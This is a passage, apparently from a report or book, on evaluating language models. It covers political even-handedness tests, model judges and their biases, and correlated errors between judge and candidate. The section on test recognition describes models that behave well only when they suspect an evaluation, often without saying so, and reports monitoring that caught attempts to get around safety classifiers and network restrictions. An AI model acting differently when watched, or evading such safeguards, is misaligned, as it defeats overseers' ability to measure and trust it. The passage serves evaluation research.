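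Companies' rules also differ. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compared them before the US midterm elections, but did not test how well the models follow them. When asked about live results, OpenAI's models provide vote counts from the Associated Press, while Claude directs users to authoritative sources and searches the web. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also uses a different kind of test, built to resemble realistic ChatGPT conversations.

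Critics may doubt a developer's motives for choosing a standard. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argued that training Claude to respect traditional values brings it into line with current political demands. Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before that administration took office. This weakens the argument about training but does not explain why Anthropic published the test when it did.

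A panel of users could judge pairs directly, but its members may disagree. When Anthropic had people grade pairs in a similar evaluation, they agreed with each other 85% of the time, less often than its model graders did. It also matters who is on the panel, since reviewers in the AdaTest study tended to favour statements by writers who shared their politics. A majority vote is a particularly poor way to settle fairness towards a minority, because the people the relation should protect can always be outvoted.

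Usage data can at least show which pairs reflect common requests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's 2025 test gave every pair equal weight. Weighting pairs by how often users make similar requests would better reflect a typical user's experience, but it would give little weight to rare requests in which bias could do the most harm.

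### When the model recognises the test

Paired prompts are good evidence about ordinary use only if the model would behave the same way outside a test. That a model should behave the same way whether or not a request looks like an evaluation is itself a metamorphic relation. To check it, the tester needs one prompt that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and the second is hard to write.

Let r be the probability that the model treats a prompt as a test, a its rate of good behaviour when it does, and b its rate when it doesn't. The tester observes good behaviour at the rate ra + (1 − r)b. For two prompts with different values of r, the observed difference is

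(r₁ − r₂)(a − b).

Suppose the model behaves well every time it suspects a test but only 60% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs of the obvious prompt and 90% of runs of the disguised one, it behaves well in 98% and 96% of runs respectively. The tester sees a difference of 2 points, although suspecting a test changes the rate by 40. Detecting the 2-point difference reliably would take more than a thousand runs of each prompt. If the model suspected a test in every run of both prompts, the difference would be zero, however badly it behaved when it didn't suspect one.

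Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment may contain an example. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI models, the answers stayed within about 5 points of those with no introduction. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker of the plain question, 94% of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. Both prompts probably looked like part of a study, so the small difference may not mean that models treat researchers like anyone else.

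A tester could estimate r by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, but the hint experiments suggest that this count will be too low. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model said less often than its predecessor that it suspected a test, although other analysis suggested that it could often tell evaluations from real use without saying so. In its system card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized".

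Developers can monitor the model on real tasks instead of disguising a test prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. That figure includes only the attempts that monitoring detected. Real tasks also differ from test prompts in content and difficulty, so a difference between the rates in tests and in real use would not show that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

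## How a model judge reaches a verdict

In Anthropic's even-handedness test, a language model decided whether two replies were equally helpful. Testers use a model judge like this when ordinary code can't apply the rule, and much of its appeal is its low cost. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed 19,500 comparisons of chatbot answers to test each judge. They put the cost at under $7 and the time at less than an hour with a cheap model, and estimate that people would need about 100 days and $82,000.

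### One question graded five ways

Suppose a user in Tokyo writes, "I'm 58 and I've had a tight pain in my chest for twenty minutes. What should I do?" Reply A is "Call 119 for an ambulance now. Don't drive yourself." Reply B is a page long. It explains that the pain could come from a strained muscle, acid reflux or the heart, and advises the user to note when it began, rest, and go to hospital if it hasn't passed in an hour. Reply A is much better because the user may be having a heart attack.

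To grade these replies, the tester writes a prompt containing the user's message, one or both replies, and instructions to give a verdict in a fixed format. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the first three forms in the table. Testers now also use rubrics and panels.

| Form | What the judge sees besides the question | What the tester asks | A possible result |
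|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scoring | One reply | How good is it, from 1 to 10? | A gets 7, B gets 8 |
| Pairwise choice | Both replies | Which is better, or is it a tie? | A |
| Reference answer | One reply and a doctor's answer | Does the reply agree with the doctor? | A does, B doesn't |
| Rubric | One reply and a doctor's criteria | Does the reply meet each criterion? | A gets 0.87, B gets −0.40 |
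| Panel | Any of the above | The same question, put to several models | Two judges out of three choose A |

In the first row, the judge relies only on its own standard for a good reply, and it may reward B for being thorough. The rubric removes most of this discretion. Suppose a doctor assigns 9 points for telling the user to call 119, 4 for advising against driving, 2 for asking the user to note when the pain began, and −8 for suggesting a wait. A reply's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. Reply A gets (9 + 4)/15 = 0.87 and reply B gets (2 − 8)/15 = −0.40.

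HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, uses this scoring rule to grade replies to health questions against criteria written by physicians. A model's overall score is its average over all cases, or 0 if that average is negative.

Pairwise choice requires many judgements when there are many models to compare. With 18 models, a judge has to compare 153 pairs of answers for each question, but would give only 18 scores if it rated each answer separately. Separate scores are less sensitive to small differences, however, and the two methods can disagree. Feng and colleagues checked whether a judge's separate scores for two answers matched its choice when it saw both. GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent of 13 judges, and its scores matched its choices in 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones.

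### From the judge's text to a score

A program has to extract the verdict from the judge's output. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical cases, the judge returns "true" or "false" for each criterion with a short reason. If the program can't read the output, it counts the criterion as unmet, so the judge's formatting mistake lowers the score of the model being graded. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) instead leaves unusable verdicts out of the calculation.

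Some judges, called "decision models", give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Suppose such a model rates an essay on a five-point scale and gives level 2 a probability of 0.40, level 3 a probability of 0.25 and level 4 a probability of 0.35. The most likely level is 2, but the average is 2.95, which rounds to 3. With Jev, using the average was significantly more accurate than using the most likely level on four of seven sets of material and never significantly less accurate. With Decider, it was better on two sets and worse on two.

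The tester also has to decide how many criteria to include in each request. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews against 41,180 criteria, and sent each criterion as a separate request. This should prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the verdicts on others. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions whether they sent criteria separately or as a whole rubric.

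### Mechanism and authority

One model could do all the grading in the chest-pain example, but its verdicts would rest on different sources. If someone challenges reply B's rubric score, the tester can cite the criterion about waiting and the doctor who wrote it, but for a score of 8 out of 10, the tester can cite only the model.

Mughal and Bilal separate this source of authority from the mechanism that computes the verdict, and they counted how often each source occurs. Of their 83 studies, 35 relied mainly on a written specification, 17 on the program's code or existing tests, 17 on what the model had learned in training, and 14 on other sources. Of the 22 studies that used a model judge, nine relied mainly on what the model had learned in training, eight on a specification, and three on criteria that a person supplied. The other two used existing code and an earlier version of the program.

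A model judge can write its own reference answer. In one experiment by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The wrong answers misled it even on some problems it could solve when asked separately. It accepted a wrong answer in 6 trials when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem in a separate session and then showed it that solution. The separate solution helped because GPT-4 had produced it before reading the wrong answers. On a problem that GPT-4 couldn't solve, its reference answer would have been wrong too.

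A rubric can have the same weakness. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16.1%, but no expert had endorsed the judges' criteria. Mughal and Bilal distinguish a specification from a model's own knowledge by whether a person can inspect it, not by who wrote it, so a judge's own rubric might count as a specification. That seems too generous unless someone who knows the subject has inspected the rubric.

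Experts' rubrics can also be wrong, or right only in some countries. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had physicians adapt 79 HealthBench cases to Japan and compared the adapted cases with a plain machine translation. In a real version of the chest-pain example, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, not to drive, and to use Japan's medical advice line. The translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised the reply for not mentioning aspirin, so the reply scored 0.51, compared with 0.84 under the adapted rubric. The fault was in the translated criterion about calling an ambulance, not in how the judge applied it. Eighteen models wrote three replies each to this case, and none of the 54 replies met that criterion, while 48 met the adapted one.

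The physicians also found mistakes that were already in HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. Adapting the rubrics changed 17.7% of the verdicts on reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% on unchanged criteria, but the ranking of the 18 models stayed largely the same.

### What GPT-4 and people agreed about in 2023

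Much of the early case for model judges came from a study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues that compared model judgments with people's. Six models answered 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then judged pairs of answers, choosing the better one or calling a tie. The table gives the results for the first part of each question.

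| | GPT-4 and a person agreed | Two people agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |

People usually quote the 85% in the second row. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed. The 85% therefore leaves out GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts as well as real ties, and covers 859 of 1,343 comparisons.

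A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did, if it usually gives the majority's verdict. Suppose each person gives that verdict with the same probability p on every question. Two people then disagree 2p(1 − p) of the time, so a disagreement rate of 19% means that p is about 0.89. A judge that always gave the majority's verdict would agree with a randomly chosen person 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement therefore suggests that its verdicts were close to the typical preference, but doesn't show that it could recognise quality that people missed.

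The figure also depends on which models are compared. Agreement was about 70% when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far better. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, an early open model not trained as an assistant, so many of the choices were easy. A developer checking whether a small change has improved a model faces much harder choices.

Agreement about preferences is also different from agreement about facts. GPT-4 and a graduate student might both prefer a clear but wrong explanation, and that would count as a success in the experiment. People's preferences weren't very firm. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

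### Medicine and other expert material

Medical rubrics are a harder test, because graders need training to tell whether a reply meets a criterion. *ClinConsensus* has 30 yes/no criteria for each case. Two separate groups of physicians graded replies from 11 models to 250 cases, so each group produced 82,500 verdicts to compare with those of model judges. The measure of agreement is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict.

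| Grader | Agreement with first group | Agreement with second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The two groups of physicians agreed with each other at 0.772 on average, about as closely as GPT-5.1 agreed with either group. The trained judge did better, but its training data probably included the same cases and criteria, with replies from other models, so its advantage may be smaller on new cases.

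These agreement scores don't show how much stricter GPT-5.1 was than the physicians. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. At these rates, GPT-5.1 would mark about 11 criteria as met for every 16 that the second group did.

*ClinConsensus* widens this difference when it combines verdicts into a score. A reply that meets fewer than 10 criteria scores zero, and one that meets s ≥ 10 criteria scores (s − 9)/21, so 16 criteria give 33% and 11 give about 10%. The threshold of 10 came from physicians' grading of answers written by other physicians, but the published scores come from GPT-5.1, which is stricter. Zheng, Li and colleagues call these scores conservative. The scores are more useful for comparing models with each other than with physicians, since switching to the trained judge left four of the top five models in place.

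Hisada and colleagues tested newer judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 997 verdicts that physicians had settled after discussion. Nine set-ups scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on a similar measure, while two physicians working separately scored 0.756 against each other. Settled verdicts are easier to match than one colleague's first opinion, because discussion removes many individual slips and odd readings, so the higher scores don't show that the models were better than a physician. The judges' scores for whole cases differed from the physicians' by 0.14 to 0.26 on average, on a scale where a perfect reply gets 1.

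Rao and Callison-Burch compared three of the cheaper current judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with human labels from seven benchmarks. The judges matched the labels 70% to 80% of the time on HealthBench criteria and 76% to 79% of the time on students' chemistry answers. They did much worse when they had to choose a level on a scale. On essays by learners of English, they gave the same level as the human raters only 14% to 30% of the time, whereas an individual rater matched the average of the others 51% of the time. On a set of chatbot replies, the judges matched the labels 39% to 55% of the time, less than the 60% they would have reached by always giving the same level.

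On most of these scales, the model judges gave lower levels than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention. If so, an expert's written rubric conveys only part of the expert's standard. Two teachers may both know that a "4" allows a few spelling mistakes, but if the rubric describes a "4" only as "good", the model judge lacks that information. Labels from the same experts can help correct the difference.

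### Order of presentation

A judge can also be influenced by features of the prompt that have nothing to do with quality. The order of the replies is the best-studied example. Let J(A, B) be 1 if the judge prefers the reply it sees first, −1 if it prefers the second, and 0 for a tie. Swapping the replies should reverse the verdict:

J(A, B) = −J(B, A).

This is a metamorphic relation with the judge as the program under test. Feng and colleagues checked it on 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. The table shows how often a pair violated the relation.

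| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Different people judged the two orders, so the last row includes differences of opinion. The rates for the models include random variation, because the researchers used the default temperature and did not subtract a same-input baseline.

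The usual fix is to ask the judge in both orders and declare a winner only if the two verdicts agree. This doubles the number of queries, and on the hard pairs it would leave GPT-5-Chat without a clear winner at least 44% of the time. That is often reasonable, because a verdict that depends on order suggests that the replies are close in quality. Choosing the order at random takes only one query per pair. The advantage of being first averages out over many comparisons, but each verdict remains unreliable.

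Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also added three worked examples to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% on pairs of very similar answers. They warn that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

Contradictions between verdicts set a minimum for the number that are wrong, just as contradictions between forecasts set a minimum for their error. Six answers give 30 verdicts when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Feng and colleagues found that, on the hard set, an average of 4.1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts and 6.7 of GPT-5-Chat's would have to change for the verdicts to fit any ranking. If the answers have a true ranking, with ties allowed, at least that many verdicts were wrong on average.

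### Length

To test for a preference for length, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer but no more informative. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. The test was small and all three judges are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges.

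A rubric stops a judge from awarding points for length itself, but it can still favour long replies. About 70% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe something the answer should include, and a longer answer has more chances to include it. Hisada and colleagues link one model's low marks for completeness to its shorter replies. Even an unbiased judge would produce this result, so the tester has to change the rubric, for example by deducting points for padding. In a pairwise test, the tester can compare replies of similar length.

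### Claimed dates and authors

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to otherwise unchanged answers. In one test, they labelled one answer as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, then swapped the labels. They tested six judges, now a few generations old, on 100 pairs of explanations of factual topics and 100 pairs of creative texts.

The swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on the explanations and 16 on the creative texts, in favour of the newer date. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the smallest shifts, at 13 and 9 points, while Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on the creative texts. An older date might be a legitimate reason to doubt a scientific explanation, which could be outdated, but it seems irrelevant to the quality of a story.

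Judges also tended to prefer answers labelled as a human's to those labelled as a language model's, and on the explanations they preferred answers labelled as an "expert's" to those labelled as an ordinary human's. Some of these labels shifted the verdicts by only 6 or 7 points, which could partly be chance with 100 pairs.

The judges' written reasons rarely revealed the influence. The dates never appeared in GPT-4o's reasons. They appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's reasons for the explanations but only 5% for the creative texts, although its verdicts shifted by about 30 points on both. A tester who reads the reasons will therefore miss most of the effect, as with the planted hints in the previous section. It is safer to remove names, dates and credentials before giving the replies to the judge. If the text of a reply includes a claim that it comes from a doctor, the tester can have the judge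 assess it with and without the claim and compare the verdicts.

### Panels and debates

A panel puts the same question to several judges and takes the majority verdict or the average score. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, so the benefit depends on how much the judges' mistakes differ.

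Feng and colleagues tested two panels of three models and counted how often swapping the order of the replies gave inconsistent verdicts. A panel of strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 6.7% of easy pairs and 24.5% of hard ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for its best member alone. A panel of weaker models improved a little more, from 13.3% to 11.6% on easy pairs and from 41.5% to 40.0% on hard ones. Both panels needed at least three times as many requests as a single judge, and the best strong model alone was far more consistent than the weaker panel.

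The researchers also tried a debate, in which copies of one model took roles such as critic and scientist and discussed the answers before voting. With a small Qwen3 model, the share of inconsistent verdicts rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. With a larger Qwen3 model, it rose from 18.0% to 26.1% on easy pairs but fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on hard ones. In follow-up tests, changing the roles, the number of rounds or the order of speaking did not make debate better than a single judge.

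## When the judge and the judged model make the same mistakes

A panel of judges improves on its members only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The same condition applies to any test that compares two attempts at the same task, and software engineers studied it closely in the 1980s.

### Two programs for one specification

For programs whose correct output nobody knows, Weyuker described the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently from the same specification. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and investigates any difference between their outputs, a method now usually called differential testing. If two payroll programs calculate different tax for the same employee, at least one is wrong. But the tester accepts any result the programs agree on, and so misses any error that both make in the same way.

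Engineers have also built the idea into working systems. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnect if two programs disagree by more than a set amount, and Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs disagree. With three or more programs, a system can take a majority vote, an approach called N-version programming. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Some advocates concluded that the individual programs didn't need to be very reliable, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

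Knight and Leveson doubted that separately written programs fail independently. They suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

To find out, they had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar reflections, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

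Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Each run produced 241 results, and a program failed the run if any of them was wrong. They checked the results against a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests. Because this program was itself a pseudo-oracle, the experiment would have missed a fault that all 28 programs shared, but such a fault would only have strengthened the conclusion.

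The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i and failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

If P₀ is the chance that no program fails on a test and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, the chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the observed failure rates, if the programs failed independently, this formula would give about 126 shared failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

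Some pairs were much worse than this average. A program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. Comparing their outputs would have missed only the failures where both gave the same wrong output, and the published counts don't show how many there were.

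About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Taking one point as the corner of an angle, the points lie on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Faults in only one program included simple slips, such as typing the wrong array index. Knight and Leveson suggest that debugging may remove slips more easily than misconceptions, which would leave the surviving faults more alike than the original ones.

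The experiment used one small problem and student programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Bounding a failure rate at one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure, by the calculation in the section on properties.

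Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models write code cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Cost had been a major obstacle since the method was first proposed in 1978. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Marking by comparison

A model judge that works out its own answer, and accepts a reply only if the two match, is a pseudo-oracle. Suppose every question has exactly one right answer. The judge then accepts a reply in two situations, so the candidate model's apparent accuracy is

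P(both right) + P(both wrong with the same answer).

The table gives an example in which the candidate is right 70% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. If they share errors, both are wrong on 16% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 75% of those.

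| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 66% |
| Both wrong, same answer (miss) | 3.6% | 12% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.4% | 4% |
| Only the candidate right (false alarm) | 14% | 4% |
| Only the judge right | 24% | 14% |
| Apparent accuracy | 59.6% | 78% |

The judge therefore underrates the candidate by about 10 points in the first case and overrates it by 8 in the second, although neither model's accuracy has changed. The share of correct verdicts also hardly changes, from 82.4% with independent errors to 84% with shared ones, because the judge raises fewer false alarms but misses more wrong answers. A developer who looked only at that share would think the judge with shared errors was slightly better, though it misses 40% of the candidate's wrong answers instead of 12%.

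Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second candidate is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent of the judge's. Its apparent accuracy is 63%, below the 78% of the weaker candidate that shares the judge's errors.

A more general formula shows when a judge inflates a score. The judge's answers differ from the truth only on the questions it gets wrong, a share 1 − j of the total if j is its accuracy. Let r be the share of those questions that the candidate also gets wrong, and s the share of these on which the two wrong answers are identical. On the questions the judge gets wrong, it accepts a share rs of the candidate's answers, whereas a share 1 − r of them are right. The overall error in the candidate's score is therefore

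(1 − j)(rs − (1 − r)) = (1 − j)((1 + s)r − 1).

The judge inflates the score if r is greater than 1/(1 + s). With s at 60%, this happens when the candidate is wrong on more than 62.5% of the questions that the judge gets wrong. Weak candidates are likely to exceed this threshold. Strong candidates often answer those questions correctly and lose credit for it, so a perfect candidate would score only j, the judge's own accuracy.

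Experiments match this prediction. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as correct. Each judge tended to inflate the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and to lower the scores of more accurate ones.

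### How often models share a wrong answer

On the same questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but also between more accurate models, even if they shared neither. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and others, measured similarity with CAPA, a metric that uses the probability a model gives each option and adjusts for the fact that two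 accurate models often agree because both are right. The paper also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Some of this agreement would probably occur even between unrelated models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two unrelated models that both answer wrongly would choose the same option more than a third of the time. The answer key may also contain mistakes, and when it does, two models that both choose the correct option appear to share an error. This would affect accurate models most.

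Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to account for question difficulty and tempting wrong options. For each question, they used the number of other models that failed to estimate each of two models' chance of failing. Two independent models that each have a 10% chance of failing should fail together on 1% of such questions, and any excess counts as dependence. Easy questions get more weight, because a shared failure there is more surprising. A second measure compares how often two models choose the same wrong option with how popular that option was among the other models that failed.

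The errors of 18 models from six families still showed significant dependence, both within families and between them. Three of the models then served as judges on other questions. The more a judge's errors depended on a candidate's, the larger the share of wrong answers among those it accepted from that candidate. The correlation was about 0.51, and about 0.45 on a separate set of maths problems. The candidates' ability may explain part of this, because a weaker model gives more wrong answers that could be accepted, even if the judge treats every model alike.

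Models make similar errors in grading as well as in answering. Rao and Callison-Burch compared rubric judges with human labels and examined the verdicts on which the decision model Jev was confident but wrong. Current low-cost judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. They agreed this often even though they write out their reasoning and Jev does not. Some of these shared errors may instead reflect the raters' unwritten conventions, mentioned in the previous section.

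### Self-preference

The most obvious reason a judge and a candidate share errors is that they are the same model. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants. In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and gave them higher scores.

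A higher score alone does not prove bias, because the judge's own summary may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, make this objection to Panickssery and colleagues' method. Comparing a judge's scores with people's scores has a different problem, since some judges are more generous than people to every model. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore fitted a model of each judge's scores that allows for both. Leaving out some adjustments, it is

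judge's score = a + bS + γ × (own output) + λ × (output of a related model).

S is the average score from human raters, a is how generous the judge is, and b is how closely it follows the human scores. Each bracketed term is 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise. If human raters give 0.5 to both the judge's own output and an unrelated model's output, and a is 0, b is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, the judge gives 0.65 to its own output and 0.40 to the other.

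They applied this to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, and judges from both companies also favoured other models in their own family. Mistral and Llama judges showed no family preference, and the small Llama 3 8B rated its own output too low. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. The two strongest models differed by only 0.02, about the size of the self-preference.

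Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the human scores could inflate these estimates. If human raters miss that the judge's own answer is better, and the judge correctly scores it higher, the formula counts the extra credit as favouritism. Replacing the human scores with those of judges from another model family gave similar results, which is reassuring unless all the judges share the same preferences.

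All nine models are now old. A medical study from September 2026 tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, collected 13,760 judgements. In the main part, eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The measure of self-preference for an answer is

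average rank from the seven other judges − rank from its own model.

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. Both rankings are of the same answer, so its quality cancels out. The first two columns of the table are derived from the published average ranks and win rates.

| Model | Average place from other judges | Average place from itself | Difference |
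|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Ansari and colleagues conclude that the size of the effect depends on the judge, and the table mostly supports this. But the figure for Claude Opus 5 could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, leaving only one place to gain. The average of 1.22 places also slightly overstates how far judges move their own answers. A judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down, so the other judges rank each answer slightly lower than impartial judges would. Correcting for this gives about 1.07 places.

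Different measures of self-preference gave different results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Comparing raw scores would have missed this preference, because a judge that gives low scores to all answers can still favour its own.

The usual precautions made little difference. The answers were already anonymous, and revealing the names reduced the preference slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. Removing the rubric left it about the same, at 1.26. Judges must therefore be responding to something in the answers themselves, which could be style or content. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, its answer may repeat the error, and as judge it may then mark down the seven answers that disagree.

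The study can't separate these explanations, because its baseline is the judgments of other models. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows how often the model's own verdict was better than theirs. The study also can't show how much judges favour other models from their own family. Judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer.

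Models from different companies can be related. Kuai and colleagues point out that developers often train one model on another's output, and that the resulting model can keep recognisable traces of the other. A judge may therefore favour a competitor's model that was trained on the judge's output.

### Judges from different developers

A mixed panel reduces the effect of self-preference. If GPT-5.6 Sol is one of eight judges, its own vote improves the average rank of its answers by 2.94/8, or about 0.37 places. On a panel of three, the improvement would be almost a full place. Testers can avoid self-preference by never letting a model grade its own output or that of its family. Spiliopoulou et al. and Ansari et al. both recommend mixed panels, but neither study tested how much such panels improve agreement with people.

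Errors that the whole panel shares are harder to remove. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time, as in the previous section's example, but every judge makes the same mistake on one question in ten, and their errors on the other questions are independent. The majority of three judges is then right about 87% of the time, compared with 90% if all the errors were independent. Adding more judges cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 90%, because the panel is always wrong on the questions where every judge makes the same mistake.

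Kuai and colleagues tested a panel of three judges, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on 500 questions. A simple majority vote was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%. When they also gave less weight to judges whose errors depended on those of other judges or the candidate, the result was 88.2%, which is no real improvement. GPT-5 is far stronger than the other two, so most of the gain probably came from giving it more weight.

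Rao and Callison-Burch tried a cheaper arrangement, in which Jev decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a judge from another developer. Even when they used the human labels to choose the confidence threshold, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. With more expensive judges as the second stage, the best gain was 1.7 points. The second judge usually failed on the cases where Jev needed help.

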